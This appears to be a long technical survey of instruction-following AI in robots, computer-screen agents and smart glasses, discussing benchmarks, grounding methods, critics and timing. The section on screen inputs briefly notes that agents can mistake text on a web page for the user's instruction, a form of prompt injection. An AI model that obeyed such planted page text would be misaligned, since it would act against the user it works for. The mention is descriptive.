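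Another test is whether a model can adapt to a different robot. Google's On-Device 2 model is small enough to run on the robot, and Parada reports that it adapts to a new two-armed robot within hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) shows that success rose with more hours of data for each task. On the SO101, which was new to the model, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3%, while the previous version reached 6.7%. On the Dexmate, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, while the previous version reached 33.3%. The SO101 figures match 1 and 8 successes out of 15, which suggests a small test, though they would also fit a multiple of 15 trials. Even so, the improvement over the previous version is unlikely to be luck. The same document lists tasks unlike those in training as a known weakness.

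### Two hundred tasks and a car factory

Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results. Google tested the model in its laboratories on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists individual tasks:

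| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The test is impressively broad, and the earlier model could not do several of the tasks at all. But it is better evidence of what the robot's hands can do than of how well it follows open-ended instructions. The developers chose the tasks in advance, and a score for taking down a hanging mug doesn't show whether the robot would choose correctly between two mugs. A 75% success rate is also too low for longer jobs. A dishwasher task with four steps of that difficulty would succeed about 32% of the time without second attempts.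 Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the advance as one in dexterity, reliability and safety, none of which is about understanding what someone said. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says the model can complete unexpected tasks but gives no figures for this.

The 96% success rate comes from a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the overall job, and version 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apollo 2's maker, Apptronik, said that a few weeks of additional training improved performance markedly and that performance dropped only slightly in the move to the real line, 智东西 reports.

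This is strong evidence that a VLA can learn one job well enough to be useful in a factory. It is weak evidence about how well a VLA follows open-ended instructions, because the production schedule determined which bracket came next and the robot had trained for exactly this work. 凤凰网科技 also notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, which affects how far the 96% can be trusted. A result of 24 successes in 25 attempts would be compatible with a true rate from 80% to 99%, and 480 in 500 with one from 94% to 97%. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would get ten in a row right about two times in three.

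### Compared with a modular system

A VLA needs far more robot data than a planner that calls ready-made skills. Black and colleagues used 10,000 hours, whereas such a planner needs demonstrations only for skills that engineers can't program, and sometimes needs none. The gap is narrowing because a trained VLA can adapt to a new robot or task from a few hours of recordings. Simulation also helps. According to 智东西, Google's Gemini 4 Argon model built simulated copies of real scenes for Gemini Robotics 2.5 and generated thousands of practice runs in them.

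Once a VLA has learned a task, it is much quicker than a general model that plans each step. In the RoboColiseum test, runs with such a planner averaged nearly two minutes per planning decision, including the movement. π0.5 computes its next second of movement in 150 milliseconds. A slow planner can work when a mug stays where it is, but not when a person is holding it out to the robot.

Modular systems are easier to inspect than VLAs. If SayCan's robot fetched the wrong thing, an engineer could look up the scores that led to the choice. When a VLA closes its gripper on the wrong mug, it may have misread the word "by", had a poor view of the kettle or repeated a habit from the demonstrations, and the motor commands it outputs don't show which. The subtask that π0.5 writes gives some insight, but the model could write "pick up the blue mug" and still reach for the white one.

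A VLA is also harder to repair because it has no separate detector to replace. The usual remedy is more demonstrations and another round of training, which may change how the robot behaves in tasks that had worked before. Some corrections are possible without retraining. Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a mechanism that adjusts movements during a task to avoid physical hazards, and 智东西 reports that it raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The mechanism can't determine which object the user meant.

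## Carrying out instructions on web pages and computer screens

Once a screen agent has found the right button, it can usually complete the step with one click, because it has no arm to control. Suppose someone asks it to "move the blue mug in my basket to the wish list". The agent takes a screenshot of the shop's page and outputs a click on the basket icon, and a program passes the click to the browser. When the basket opens, the agent takes a new screenshot, finds the row with the blue mug and clicks "Move to wish list" in that row. A third screenshot shows whether the mug has left the basket. The agent repeats this loop until it outputs a "finished" action or reaches its step limit.

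Like a robot's policy, the agent chooses an action based on the instruction and what it has observed so far. To save tokens, it usually keeps every past action in its history but only the last few screenshots, as Lee, Khan and colleagues explain in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026). An action typically consists of a description, such as "click the basket icon", and an event, such as a left click at (1480, 62). The browser receives only the coordinates, so an agent that describes the correct button but gives the wrong coordinates may click the button next to it.

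### Page code, accessibility tree and pixels

An agent can also read a web page's code. HTML lists the text, links and buttons on a page, so the agent gets their exact names and can tell the browser to click an element without working out where it is on the screen. But the code of a busy shop page can run to many thousands of tokens, mostly about layout. It may also leave out details the user mentions. If the user asks for the blue mug, but the shop calls it "Mug 300 ml" and only the photograph shows that it is blue, the agent can't identify it from the code.

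Browsers and operating systems also build an accessibility tree, mainly for software that reads the screen aloud to blind people. It gives the role, name and state of each element, for example a button called "Move to wish list" that is active. The tree is much shorter than the code, but its quality depends on the developers. An unlabeled icon may appear only as "button", and a map or an image editor that draws its own interface may appear as one empty area.

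Pixels work in any program and show what a person would see, including a pop-up that covers the button, but the agent has to find the position of everything it clicks. Many systems combine a screenshot with a list of elements from the code or the tree, so the agent can read names from the list and colours from the picture. The list may still include a button that a cookie banner is hiding. With any of these inputs, an agent can mistake text on a page for the user's instruction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is less prone to this than Opus 5.

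### What SeeAct found

SeeAct, a web agent that researchers at Ohio State University presented in 2024, worked in two stages. In the first, GPT-4V described the next step in words based on a screenshot, and the second matched this description to an element on the page. When a person did the matching by hand, the agent completed about half of its tasks on live websites, so GPT-4V's descriptions were often correct.

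The researchers tried three ways to automate the matching. In the first, GPT-4V described the element's text and type, and a program searched the code for it. In the second, GPT-4V chose from a list of elements taken from the code, and in the third, it picked a label drawn on the screenshot. The list worked best, but it did much worse than the person. Drawn labels had worked well on photographs, but web pages have so many small elements close together that GPT-4V often gave the wrong label.

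Developers have since trained models to find the point on a screenshot that an instruction refers to, a task called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. The training data are large collections of screenshots with instructions and correct positions. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only four billion parameters on about 4.5 million examples. Such models can choose where to click without a list of elements, so they can be used in programs that have no page code.

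### Small icons on large screens

A toolbar icon on a 4K monitor (3840 by 2160 pixels) may be 24 pixels wide. If software reduces the screenshot threefold, to 1280 by 720, the icon shrinks to 8 pixels wide, and its total pixel count falls from 576 to 64. Those 64 pixels fill at most a third of a 14-by-14-pixel patch, so the encoder has to describe them together with their surroundings. A magnifying glass and a speech bubble may then look much the same.

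The developer may not know that it is happening. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, found that commercial services silently shrank large screenshots. OpenAI's service reduced the longer side to about 1,024 pixels, which would leave 6.4 pixels of the icon's width, and Anthropic's to at most 1,568, which would leave 9.8. The program also has to convert the model's answer back to the size of the screen. If the model points to x = 400 in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, the correct position is

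400 × 3840 / 1024 = 1500

Without this conversion, the click would land 1,100 pixels too far to the left.

Keeping the full screenshot avoids the loss but takes more computation. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a 4K screen produces 8,100 visual tokens, while the reduced version produces 900.

Zooming provides more detail only where the agent needs it. The model picks a promising region in the reduced screenshot, and a program cuts that region out of the original and enlarges it. If the region is 960 pixels wide and the program displays it at 1,280, the icon becomes 32 pixels wide. For a region that starts at x₀ and a click at x′ in the enlarged picture, the position on the screen is

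x = x₀ + x′ · 960 / 1280

so x₀ = 1920 and x′ = 640 give x = 2400.

If the first region doesn't contain the icon, zooming in further can't help. *DRS-GUI* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the search narrow the view, move it elsewhere or widen it again. A separate program lists the elements in each region and scores how well their descriptions fit the instruction. The search uses these scores to decide where to look next. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional programs, DRS-GUI improved the results of two older seven-billion-parameter models by 14% without retraining them.

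### Writing coordinates or choosing a patch

Many screen models write the position of a click as text, one token at a time. In *PixelOne*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted an average of about 35 runs of the language model per click for GUI-Owl-1.5. Other models need only one run. GUI-Swift reads the coordinates from fixed places in its output, each of which covers a set range of positions. GUI-Actor scores the patches of the screenshot against the instruction and selects the best one, without predicting coordinates.

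A patch may be larger than the button, so choosing the right patch doesn't guarantee a hit. PixelOne therefore makes a second choice inside the patch:

j* = argmaxⱼ aⱼ

k* = argmaxₖ z_{j*,k}

Here aⱼ is the score of patch j, and z_{j*,k} is the score of pixel k in the winning patch. Both scores come from the same run of the model.

In the second choice, the model can miss the target even when it assigns most of the probability to it. Suppose it gives ten pixels on an icon a probability of 9% each and one pixel beside the icon 10%. The icon has 90% of the probability, but the model clicks the most probable pixel, which is outside it. To prevent this, Tian and colleagues trained the model to score pixels on the target above all the others in the patch. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 4.1 points in a test that kept the choice of patch the same.

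PixelOne also learned from a slower model that zooms in three rounds, though PixelOne itself does not zoom when in use. The slower model divides the screen into a four-by-four grid, keeps the two best cells, and searches each with finer grids. PixelOne starts with that model's parameters and learns to reproduce its probabilities. Together, these two steps raised average accuracy on four tests by 12.2 points for a small version and 3.6 points for a larger one.

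Tian and colleagues ran their own and other open models on the same four tests. The times are averages over all four:

| Model | How it gives the position | ScreenSpot-Pro | Time per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Swift-4B | Fixed coordinate ranges | 29.2% | 0.12 s |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Coordinates as text | 69.6% | 1.09 s |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Coordinates as text | 72.0% | 0.58 s |
| PixelOne-Pro-4B | Patch, then pixel | 68.1% | 0.32 s |
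| PixelOne-Pro-35B-A3B | Patch, then pixel | 72.0% | 0.43 s |

GUI-Swift is the fastest, but it shrinks large screenshots and misses most of these small targets. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show which way of giving a position is best in general. UI-Venus-2 had the highest average accuracy over the four tests, 85.0%, compared with 83.8% for the larger PixelOne.

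### Current scores

The best closed models score much higher than these on ScreenSpot-Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all without tools. Locating a described element is now much less of an obstacle than it was for SeeAct.

ScreenSpot-Pro tests only single clicks, whereas OSWorld gives the agent a working desktop computer and 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results for the repaired version of the test, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in August 2026 without using the accessibility tree or writing code to carry out its actions. The leading system on the full board, which also includes agents that can do either, reached 90.2%.

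gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* gives the usual human baseline as 72.4%. It comes from the original 2024 test, and the maintainers have since fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, so people would probably do better on the repaired version. The models have passed the published baseline, but this doesn't show they are more reliable than someone who knows the software.

OSWorld 2.0 allows runs of up to 500 steps and gives partial credit. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI used only tasks that work offline and notes that Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, so it would still be a slow way to do many small jobs. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and lists computer use among the improvements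 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Live websites are harder to use as a test because they change. The agent that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 87% on WebVoyager, which uses real sites, but 58.1% on WebArena, which uses its own copies of sites, according to gentic.news. Those scores are now out of date. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. With updated software around the model, it also finished tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure measures how often it would complete a booking or move the right mug to a wish list on a live site.

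A final score also does not show what went wrong during a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, roughly nine per task. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Its failures and those of other models included wrong clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

### Weak regions of the screen

Some models miss a button because of where it is on the screen. *SCREENHAYSTACK* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by placing three kinds of icon at each position in a 40 by 40 grid on ten large screenshots, which gives 10 × 3 × 1,600 = 48,000 tests per model. Because the icon and the instruction stayed the same while the position changed, a drop in accuracy in one part of the grid points to a problem with that position.

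All five open models had weak regions, and each had its own pattern. Qwen3-VL-32B was poor in a band across the middle of the screen, while two others were weaker towards the right. Li and colleagues then marked the worst fifth of the grid for each model and checked whether real ScreenSpot-Pro targets in those areas were also harder to hit:

| Model | Share of grid with accuracy below 80% | Real targets outside the worst fifth | Real targets inside it |
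|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 46% | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 63% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22% | 50.7% | 41.9% |

This comparison alone could be misleading, because the buttons in a weak region might also be smaller or harder to recognise. So Li and colleagues shifted whole screenshots, wrapping whatever moved past one edge round to the opposite edge. Moving a target into a weak region lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that left the target in the same kind of region changed accuracy by less than one point, which is strong evidence that position itself affects accuracy.

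Uneven training data may be one cause, since menus and toolbars usually appear near the edges. When Li and colleagues left one area of the screen without targets in a set of artificial training data, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy over the whole screen was 77.4%. Adding examples in that area raised it to 94.1%. The benefit was smaller with ordinary data. Training on 100,000 real clicks raised the model's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 50.3% to 59.5%. Moving targets to random positions brought it to 60.4%, and moving them into the weak regions brought it to 61.5%. Li and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, so it is unclear whether those have similar gaps.

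### Left, right and inside

A user may identify a button by its position, as in "click the button to the right of the blue mug". GUI-Primitives tests seven such relations with 994 paired instructions. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot, but one might refer to the element to the left of "Save" and the other to the element to its right. A model that always clicks the most noticeable button can get only one of them right.

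None of the 19 models that Jahin and Parvez tested clicked the correct element more than 32% of the time. People chose correctly in 96.9% of cases, but they had the easier task of choosing between two given elements. Depending on the model, 60% to 92% of clicks landed on neither of the two elements. Clicks that landed on one of them were usually correct for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and first and second in a list. For inside and outside a panel, and for visible and hidden elements, they were correct only about half the time.

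So the models often got the relation right but failed to locate the element. To check this, Jahin and Parvez drew numbered marks on the two elements and had the models answer with a number, as in set-of-mark prompting. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%. OS-Atlas, a model trained for screens, rose from 10% to 52%, but guessing between two marks would give 50%. Marking only the two relevant elements also removed most of the search. A working agent would have to mark every button on the screen, so its gain would probably be smaller. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help significantly.

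Only 290 of the instructions used real screenshots. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, is older than the models with the best ScreenSpot-Pro scores. Among ten of the models, those that did better on ScreenSpot-Pro also tended to do better on this test, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so current frontier models would probably score higher, but the correlation doesn't show by how much.

The wording of an instruction can affect whether a model finds the right screen element, even when the meaning stays the same. Shi and colleagues described each of 564 screen elements in four equivalent ways. Qwen3-VL-4B found 17.4% of the elements with some of the wordings but not all four. BiGrounder's training includes writing instructions for a given point and then finding the point again from those instructions. This reduced the share to 14.8%.

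### How errors add up

If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, the chance that they all succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

This assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never catches an error. In practice, errors cluster in particular places. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, examined eight agents on three Android apps and three websites. They grouped screens by what a user can do there, so two product pages that look different but both let the user buy something count as one state. They then calculated a success rate for every state:

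C(s) = successful actions in state s / visits to state s

They also did this for each transition between states. An agent that repeatedly fails to leave the search page needs a different fix from one that gets stuck within it, even if both have the same overall score.

On average, 60.4% of the failures occurred in 20% of the states, partly because some states get more visits than others. On the two apps and one website for which Zhang and colleagues break down the visits, the busiest quarter of the states accounted for about half of all steps. A stronger result came from adding advice to the agents' instructions only in states where they often failed, which raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 points. Adding advice in every state lowered the share by 3.2 points, apparently because the extra text interfered where the agents had been doing well. In a stricter test on recordings that had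 not been used to find the weak states, the average gain for seven agents was 1.9 points.

Gains of this size can matter more than they seem to. Suppose 18 of the 20 steps succeed 99.5% of the time and the other two only 54.5%. The average is still 95%, but the chance of finishing is

0.995¹⁸ × 0.545² ≈ 0.27

Advice raised success in the weak states by 18.1 points on average. The same gain on these two steps would raise the average over all steps by only 1.8 points, to 96.8%, but it would raise the chance of finishing from 27% to 48%. This is an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues scored single steps, but it shows why developers should look for the worst steps.

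### Checking a click before making it

A critic is a second model that checks an action before the computer carries it out, which matters most when the action can't be undone. Some critics rely mainly on the agent's description of its next action, so they may approve "click Move to wish list" even if the coordinates are those of "Remove".

Lee and colleagues built a critic called HiViG that draws a red cross on the screenshot where an agent proposes to click. The critic identifies what lies under the cross, predicts what the click would change and judges whether that would help with the user's task. If not, it explains the error and the agent proposes another action. They trained the critic on correct actions and altered versions covering 12 types of error, such as typing before clicking on the search field. In 30% of the examples they hid the agent's description, which forced the critic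 to rely on the screenshot.

With HiViG, the average success rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on web, mobile and desktop tasks rose from 41.4% to 50.4%. The largest gain was on web tasks, from 30.5% to 45.5%. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 31.0% to 38.3% on average. Some of the improvement comes from a running summary that HiViG also keeps of what the agent has already achieved, which helps the agent avoid repeating steps. Another critic, GUI-Critic-R1, lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average from 41.4% to 36.1%.

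The earlier calculation shows why even an imperfect critic can help. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong clicks, also rejects 10% of correct ones, and the agent gets one more attempt that is right 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.9 + (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8) × 0.95 ≈ 0.983

and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to about 71%. As with a robot's second grasp, the gain is smaller if the agent repeats its mistake.

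### When the page changes before the click

A critic lengthens the time between the screenshot and the click, and the page may change during that delay. Suppose the agent correctly chooses "Move to wish list" beside the blue mug, but an advertisement then loads at the top of the page and pushes everything down by 60 pixels. The click lands at the old position, where the "Remove" button of the row above could now be.

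An agent with access to the page code can refer to the button itself and let the browser find its current position. This works when the page moves the button, but may fail when the page replaces it with a new one. An agent that uses only pixels can take another screenshot just before clicking and compare the area around the target with the first one. If the area has changed, the agent should look for the button again. The page could still change between the second screenshot and the click, but that gap can be a fraction of a second, compared with several seconds after the first screenshot if the model reasons at length.

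An agent that takes its next screenshot too early can mistake a successful click for a failed one. If a menu takes half a second to open and the agent looks after 0.2 seconds, it may click again and close the menu. Waiting until the screen stops changing usually prevents this, except on pages with a video or an animation, where the agent has to watch only the part it expects to change.

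## Guiding a person through glasses or a headset

An agent that only gives advice while a person loads the dishwasher needs to know how far the person has got, but it doesn't need an arm or a mouse pointer. "Put the mug on the rack" helps someone who is holding the mug, but not someone who put it there ten seconds ago.

The easiest kind of help is answering a question, such as "can this mug go in the dishwasher?", because the wearer has chosen the moment and is probably looking at the mug. Drawing a mark over the mug is harder, because the glasses must locate the mug and keep the mark on it as the wearer's head moves. Speaking without being asked is harder still. If the wearer is about to put a hand-painted mug in the dishwasher, the assistant has to notice the problem and decide to mention it before the wearer closes the door.

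### Glasses on the market in late 2026

Most current glasses answer questions. Google and Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear has a camera, microphones and speakers but no display. *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR* (Mehta, 2026) gives a starting price of $395 and an availability date of 10 December 2026. In *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall*, Google's Izadi (2026) says the glasses can explain a confusing parking sign, translate a menu aloud and give directions based on which way the wearer is facing.

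Gemini, the assistant in these glasses, uses the camera only when the wearer tells it to look. In *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, Brown (2026) describes holding up an object during a half-hour trial and asking, "Hey Gemini, what is this thing?" Gemini replied that it didn't know. Google explained that the request had to include an instruction to look. This rule protects privacy, but most people would take "this thing" as a request to look. Gemini also can't warn the wearer about the hand-painted mug unless the wearer has already asked it to look.

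Glasses on Meta's platform offer similar help. *I've never owned smart glasses* (Grush, 2026) mentions live translation and object identification. One model, the Meta Ray-Ban Display, also has a built-in screen.

For blind and low-vision users, Google added Guided Vision to its phone assistant in October 2026, and Brown reports that the new glasses have it too. On a phone, it describes the surroundings and tells the user to pan right, tilt down or step back if it needs a better view (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*). Someone who can't see whether a mug is in the picture needs this help before the assistant can answer questions about it. They also can't check the answer at a glance, so a misread expiry date is more likely to go unnoticed. Google warns against using the feature to navigate or detect obstacles, and says it shouldn't replace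 a cane, according to a Ukrainian news report (InternetUA, 2026, *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру*). These reports cover a product launch, not a trial with blind users, so they don't show how often the spoken directions bring the right object into view.

### Keeping a mark on the mug

Snap's Specs, which cost $2,195, can overlay graphics on what the wearer sees. They have a transparent display in each lens and six cameras, two facing outwards and four for tracking the hands. Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) describes an app that lays lessons over a real drum kit. The display has a 51-degree field of view, so the wearer has to turn towards a mug far off to one side before the glasses can mark it.

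Snap reports a delay of 7 milliseconds between a head movement and the updated picture. If the wearer's head turns at 100 degrees a second, a mark lags by 0.7 degrees, or about 1.2 centimetres on a mug one metre away. A VLM that took 350 milliseconds to reposition the mark would leave it 35 degrees behind. Glasses therefore need fast tracking to hold the mark at a point in the room, while a slower model decides which object to mark. If someone moves the mug, the mark stays where the mug was until the software finds it again.

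The hardware also affects how useful the guidance is. After about a week with Specs, Brown (2026) praised the display in *Snap's $2,195 Specs are a brilliant tech demo* but found the view through the lenses slightly warped, out of focus and full of reflections. The review pair weighed 138 grams, over five times as much as Brown's ordinary glasses, and people nearby could hear the sound even at low volume. The voice command that starts the assistant worked reliably. Bell (2026), in *Snap Specs review*, found the hand-tracking failures very frustrating. Voice control matters more than hand tracking during physical work, because someone with a mug in each hand can't pinch the air to press a virtual button.

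Neither reviewer measured whether people work better with the glasses on, as the Speech-to-Spatial trial did for a headset.

### Knowing what the wearer has already done

A person who asks "where does this go?" while unloading a bag expects the assistant to know what they are holding and what they have already done. In *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide*, Qorbani, Paynabar and Moghaddam (2025) tested which information most helps an assistant answer such questions. They used HoloAssist, a collection of Microsoft Research recordings in which a human instructor talks people wearing headsets through practical tasks. The tasks include making coffee, assembling a computer and changing a circuit breaker.

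Qorbani and colleagues took 625 questions that people had asked during 141 of these tasks and had GPT-4o, by now an old OpenAI model, answer each one four times. Every version received the earlier questions and answers. The first version otherwise had only the name of the task and its usual duration, and each later version received one more kind of information. Human raters then scored the answers:

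| Information given to the model | Share of questions on which its answer was rated best |
|---|---|
| Task and usual duration | 29.3% |
| The same, plus the usual steps | 43.8% |
| The same, plus the current step | 65.3% |
| The same, plus hand actions so far | 81.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because tied answers all count as best. A hand action is a verb and a noun, such as "grab screw". If someone asks "where does this go?", a last action of "grab mug" would show that "this" means the mug. In a further test, judged by another language model, leaving out the hand actions lowered the scores more than leaving out any other kind of information. Hand actions alone gave a median score of about 4 out of 5, as did the current step alone.

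The order of the results is plausible, but a live system would probably gain less. GPT-4o received no images, and annotators had labelled the hand actions in the recordings. A camera system would have to recognise the actions itself, and if it reported "grab kettle" by mistake, the assistant could give confident advice about the wrong object. The scoring may also have favoured the fullest version. The judge was told to give top marks for relevance to answers grounded in the provided context and hand actions, which the other three versions had not received. Qorbani and colleagues also used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to compare the answers with what the instructor had said. The fullest version scored slightly lower than the first, 0.51 against 0.54, but they consider the measure too insensitive to show the difference.

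### Listening or speaking, second by second

People rarely ask for help with a mistake they haven't noticed. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) trained a model to help without being asked, using the instructors in HoloAssist as examples. The model is based on MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model that can receive sound and video while speaking.

Every second, the model receives one video frame and one second of sound, then outputs a marker for either listening or speaking. With a speaking marker, it also writes a few words, which another part of the model turns into speech.

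Kim decided against making training data for this by having a synthetic voice read out written instructions from an existing dataset. A written instruction appears all at once but takes time to say, so if the voice started when the text had appeared, the person in the video might already be doing what the voice was still explaining. The instructors in HoloAssist had spoken aloud, so their timing suited speech.

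The recordings mixed both voices and the background noise in one channel, and HoloAssist had shifted the pitch of the voices to hide people's identities. Kim therefore kept the background sounds and generated new voices from the transcripts, discarding any version that ran longer than the original. This left 1,249 sessions (about 92 hours) for training and 170 for testing.

Training had two stages. First, the model learned to imitate the instructors on 13,676 one-minute clips, each centred on something the instructor said. The second stage was direct preference optimisation. The model produced ten responses to each clip, a program scored their timing, and the model learned to prefer the best response to one chosen at random from the three worst. This stage used 5,335 pairs of responses.

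The imitation stage is hard because the assistant should stay silent most of the time. For the live video assistant AURA 2.0, Li and colleagues built similar data in which the assistant may start a conversation unasked. In each of its three training stages, about 95% to 97% of the correct decisions were to stay silent, so a model that never spoke would be right about that often but useless. To prevent this, they gave less weight in training to decisions the model already got right with confidence, such as obvious cases for staying silent.

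### The timing window

Kim compared when each system started to speak with when the human instructor did. A start counts as correct if it comes no more than 2.5 seconds before the instructor's or 1.5 seconds after it. The window is wider on the early side because early advice disrupts people less than late advice.

Precision P is the share of the system's utterances that match one of the instructor's. Recall R is the share of the instructor's utterances that the system matched. The F1 score combines them:

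F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the instructor speaks ten times and the assistant six times, with three matches, precision is 3/6 = 0.5, recall is 3/10 = 0.3, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so an assistant that talks constantly or hardly at all should not score well.

Each score in the table is an average over the 170 test sessions, so the F1 column doesn't exactly match the F1 calculated from the two columns before it. The last column shows the time from the end of the assistant's speech to the wearer's next action. A negative number means the assistant was still talking when the wearer acted.

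| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 0.379 | 0.019 | 0.022 | −3.2 s |
| gpt-realtime-2 (OpenAI) | 0.256 | 0.019 | 0.024 | −16.1 s |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 before training | 0.259 | 0.108 | 0.113 | −4.7 s |
| ProAssist with a synthetic voice | 0.479 | 0.158 | 0.195 | −0.4 s |
| EgoVoice after imitation | 0.467 | 0.235 | 0.274 | +1.6 s |
| EgoVoice after both stages | 0.482 | 0.285 | 0.324 | +1.8 s |
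| Human instructor | | | | +1.7 s |

The two commercial services did badly mainly because they wait for the user to speak, and people are mostly quiet while they work. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they understand the video. ProAssist, a 2025 model that generates text guidance from video, is a fairer comparison because its makers also used HoloAssist.

EgoVoice is clearly better timed than the others, but its recall of 0.285 means it missed most of the moments when the instructor spoke. A language model that judged whole sessions rated it about 2.2 out of 5. Human raters preferred it to the untrained MiniCPM-o 4.5 in 45% of comparisons and preferred the untrained model in 33%. These raters only watched video clips. The people in the recordings couldn't react to the advice, so the test can't show whether it would have helped them.

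All the systems received the name of the task and its steps in advance. Without this information, the imitation-trained version's F1 fell from 0.274 to 0.240 and its overall rating fell from 2.23 to 1.81. In a home, the wearer would have to state the task or the assistant would have to recognise it.

### Finishing before the wearer acts

An instruction that starts on time can still end too late. If the wearer acts at time a and the instruction takes D seconds to say, the assistant has to start at time s, where

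s ≤ a − D

Suppose the wearer will put a mug on the rack in four seconds. At 2.5 words a second, the 12-word instruction "Turn the mug upside down before you put it on the rack" takes 4.8 seconds to say, so the assistant couldn't finish in time even if it started immediately. "Upside down" takes 0.8 seconds, which leaves the assistant up to 3.2 seconds to watch before it has to speak.

ProAssist's instructions averaged 16.6 words and EgoVoice's 7.8, which take 6.6 and 3.1 seconds to say at the same speaking rate. Kim gave ProAssist a synthetic voice and assumed no processing delay, yet in 62% of its well-timed interventions the speech was still playing when the wearer began the next action. For EgoVoice, the share was 24% after imitation and 28% after both stages. Many instructions therefore came too late, even though there were 1.8 seconds to spare on average.

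Sending video from the glasses to a distant server adds a long delay to D, so the assistant has to decide even earlier. It then has less evidence for predicting the wearer's next action, and will more often give advice about something the wearer wasn't going to do.

Better timing scores don't guarantee better advice. One version of EgoVoice reached a timing F1 of 0.345, above the 0.324 of the version Kim chose, by talking more often. But it said little of use, and its overall rating was lower, 2.04 against 2.18.

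### How the cooking tests work

Timing scores for cooking assistants have a similar problem. Two sets of recordings, Qualcomm Interactive Cooking and Ego-MC-Bench, test whether a model can tell when someone has finished a recipe step and whether they made a mistake. In Ego-MC-Bench, a human coach commented while the person cooked.

*Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) describes the procedure for both. Every five seconds, the model receives the current step's instruction and the frames recorded since the step began, up to 240 of them. It has to answer whether the step is complete and, if not, whether the cook has made a mistake. It moves on to the next instruction only after confirming that the current step is complete.

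Two scores summarise the result. Completion accuracy is the share of mistake-free steps that the model confirms within 15 seconds of their actual end. A step counts as a failure if the model raises even one false alarm during it. Mistake F1 is the F1 score for the model's alarms, where an alarm is correct if it comes within 15 seconds of a mistake marked in the recording.

The two scores trade off against each other. Raising many alarms may help a model catch more mistakes but lose it most of its completed steps. A model that never raises an alarm can't lose steps this way, but its mistake F1 is zero.

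### A timer that never sees the video

Chen tried a rule that uses no images. It raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and confirms the step at 30 seconds. On Ego-MC-Bench, this timer reached a mistake F1 of 0.373, compared with 0.27 for the best published result. The timer confirmed no step in time, because its alarm came first.

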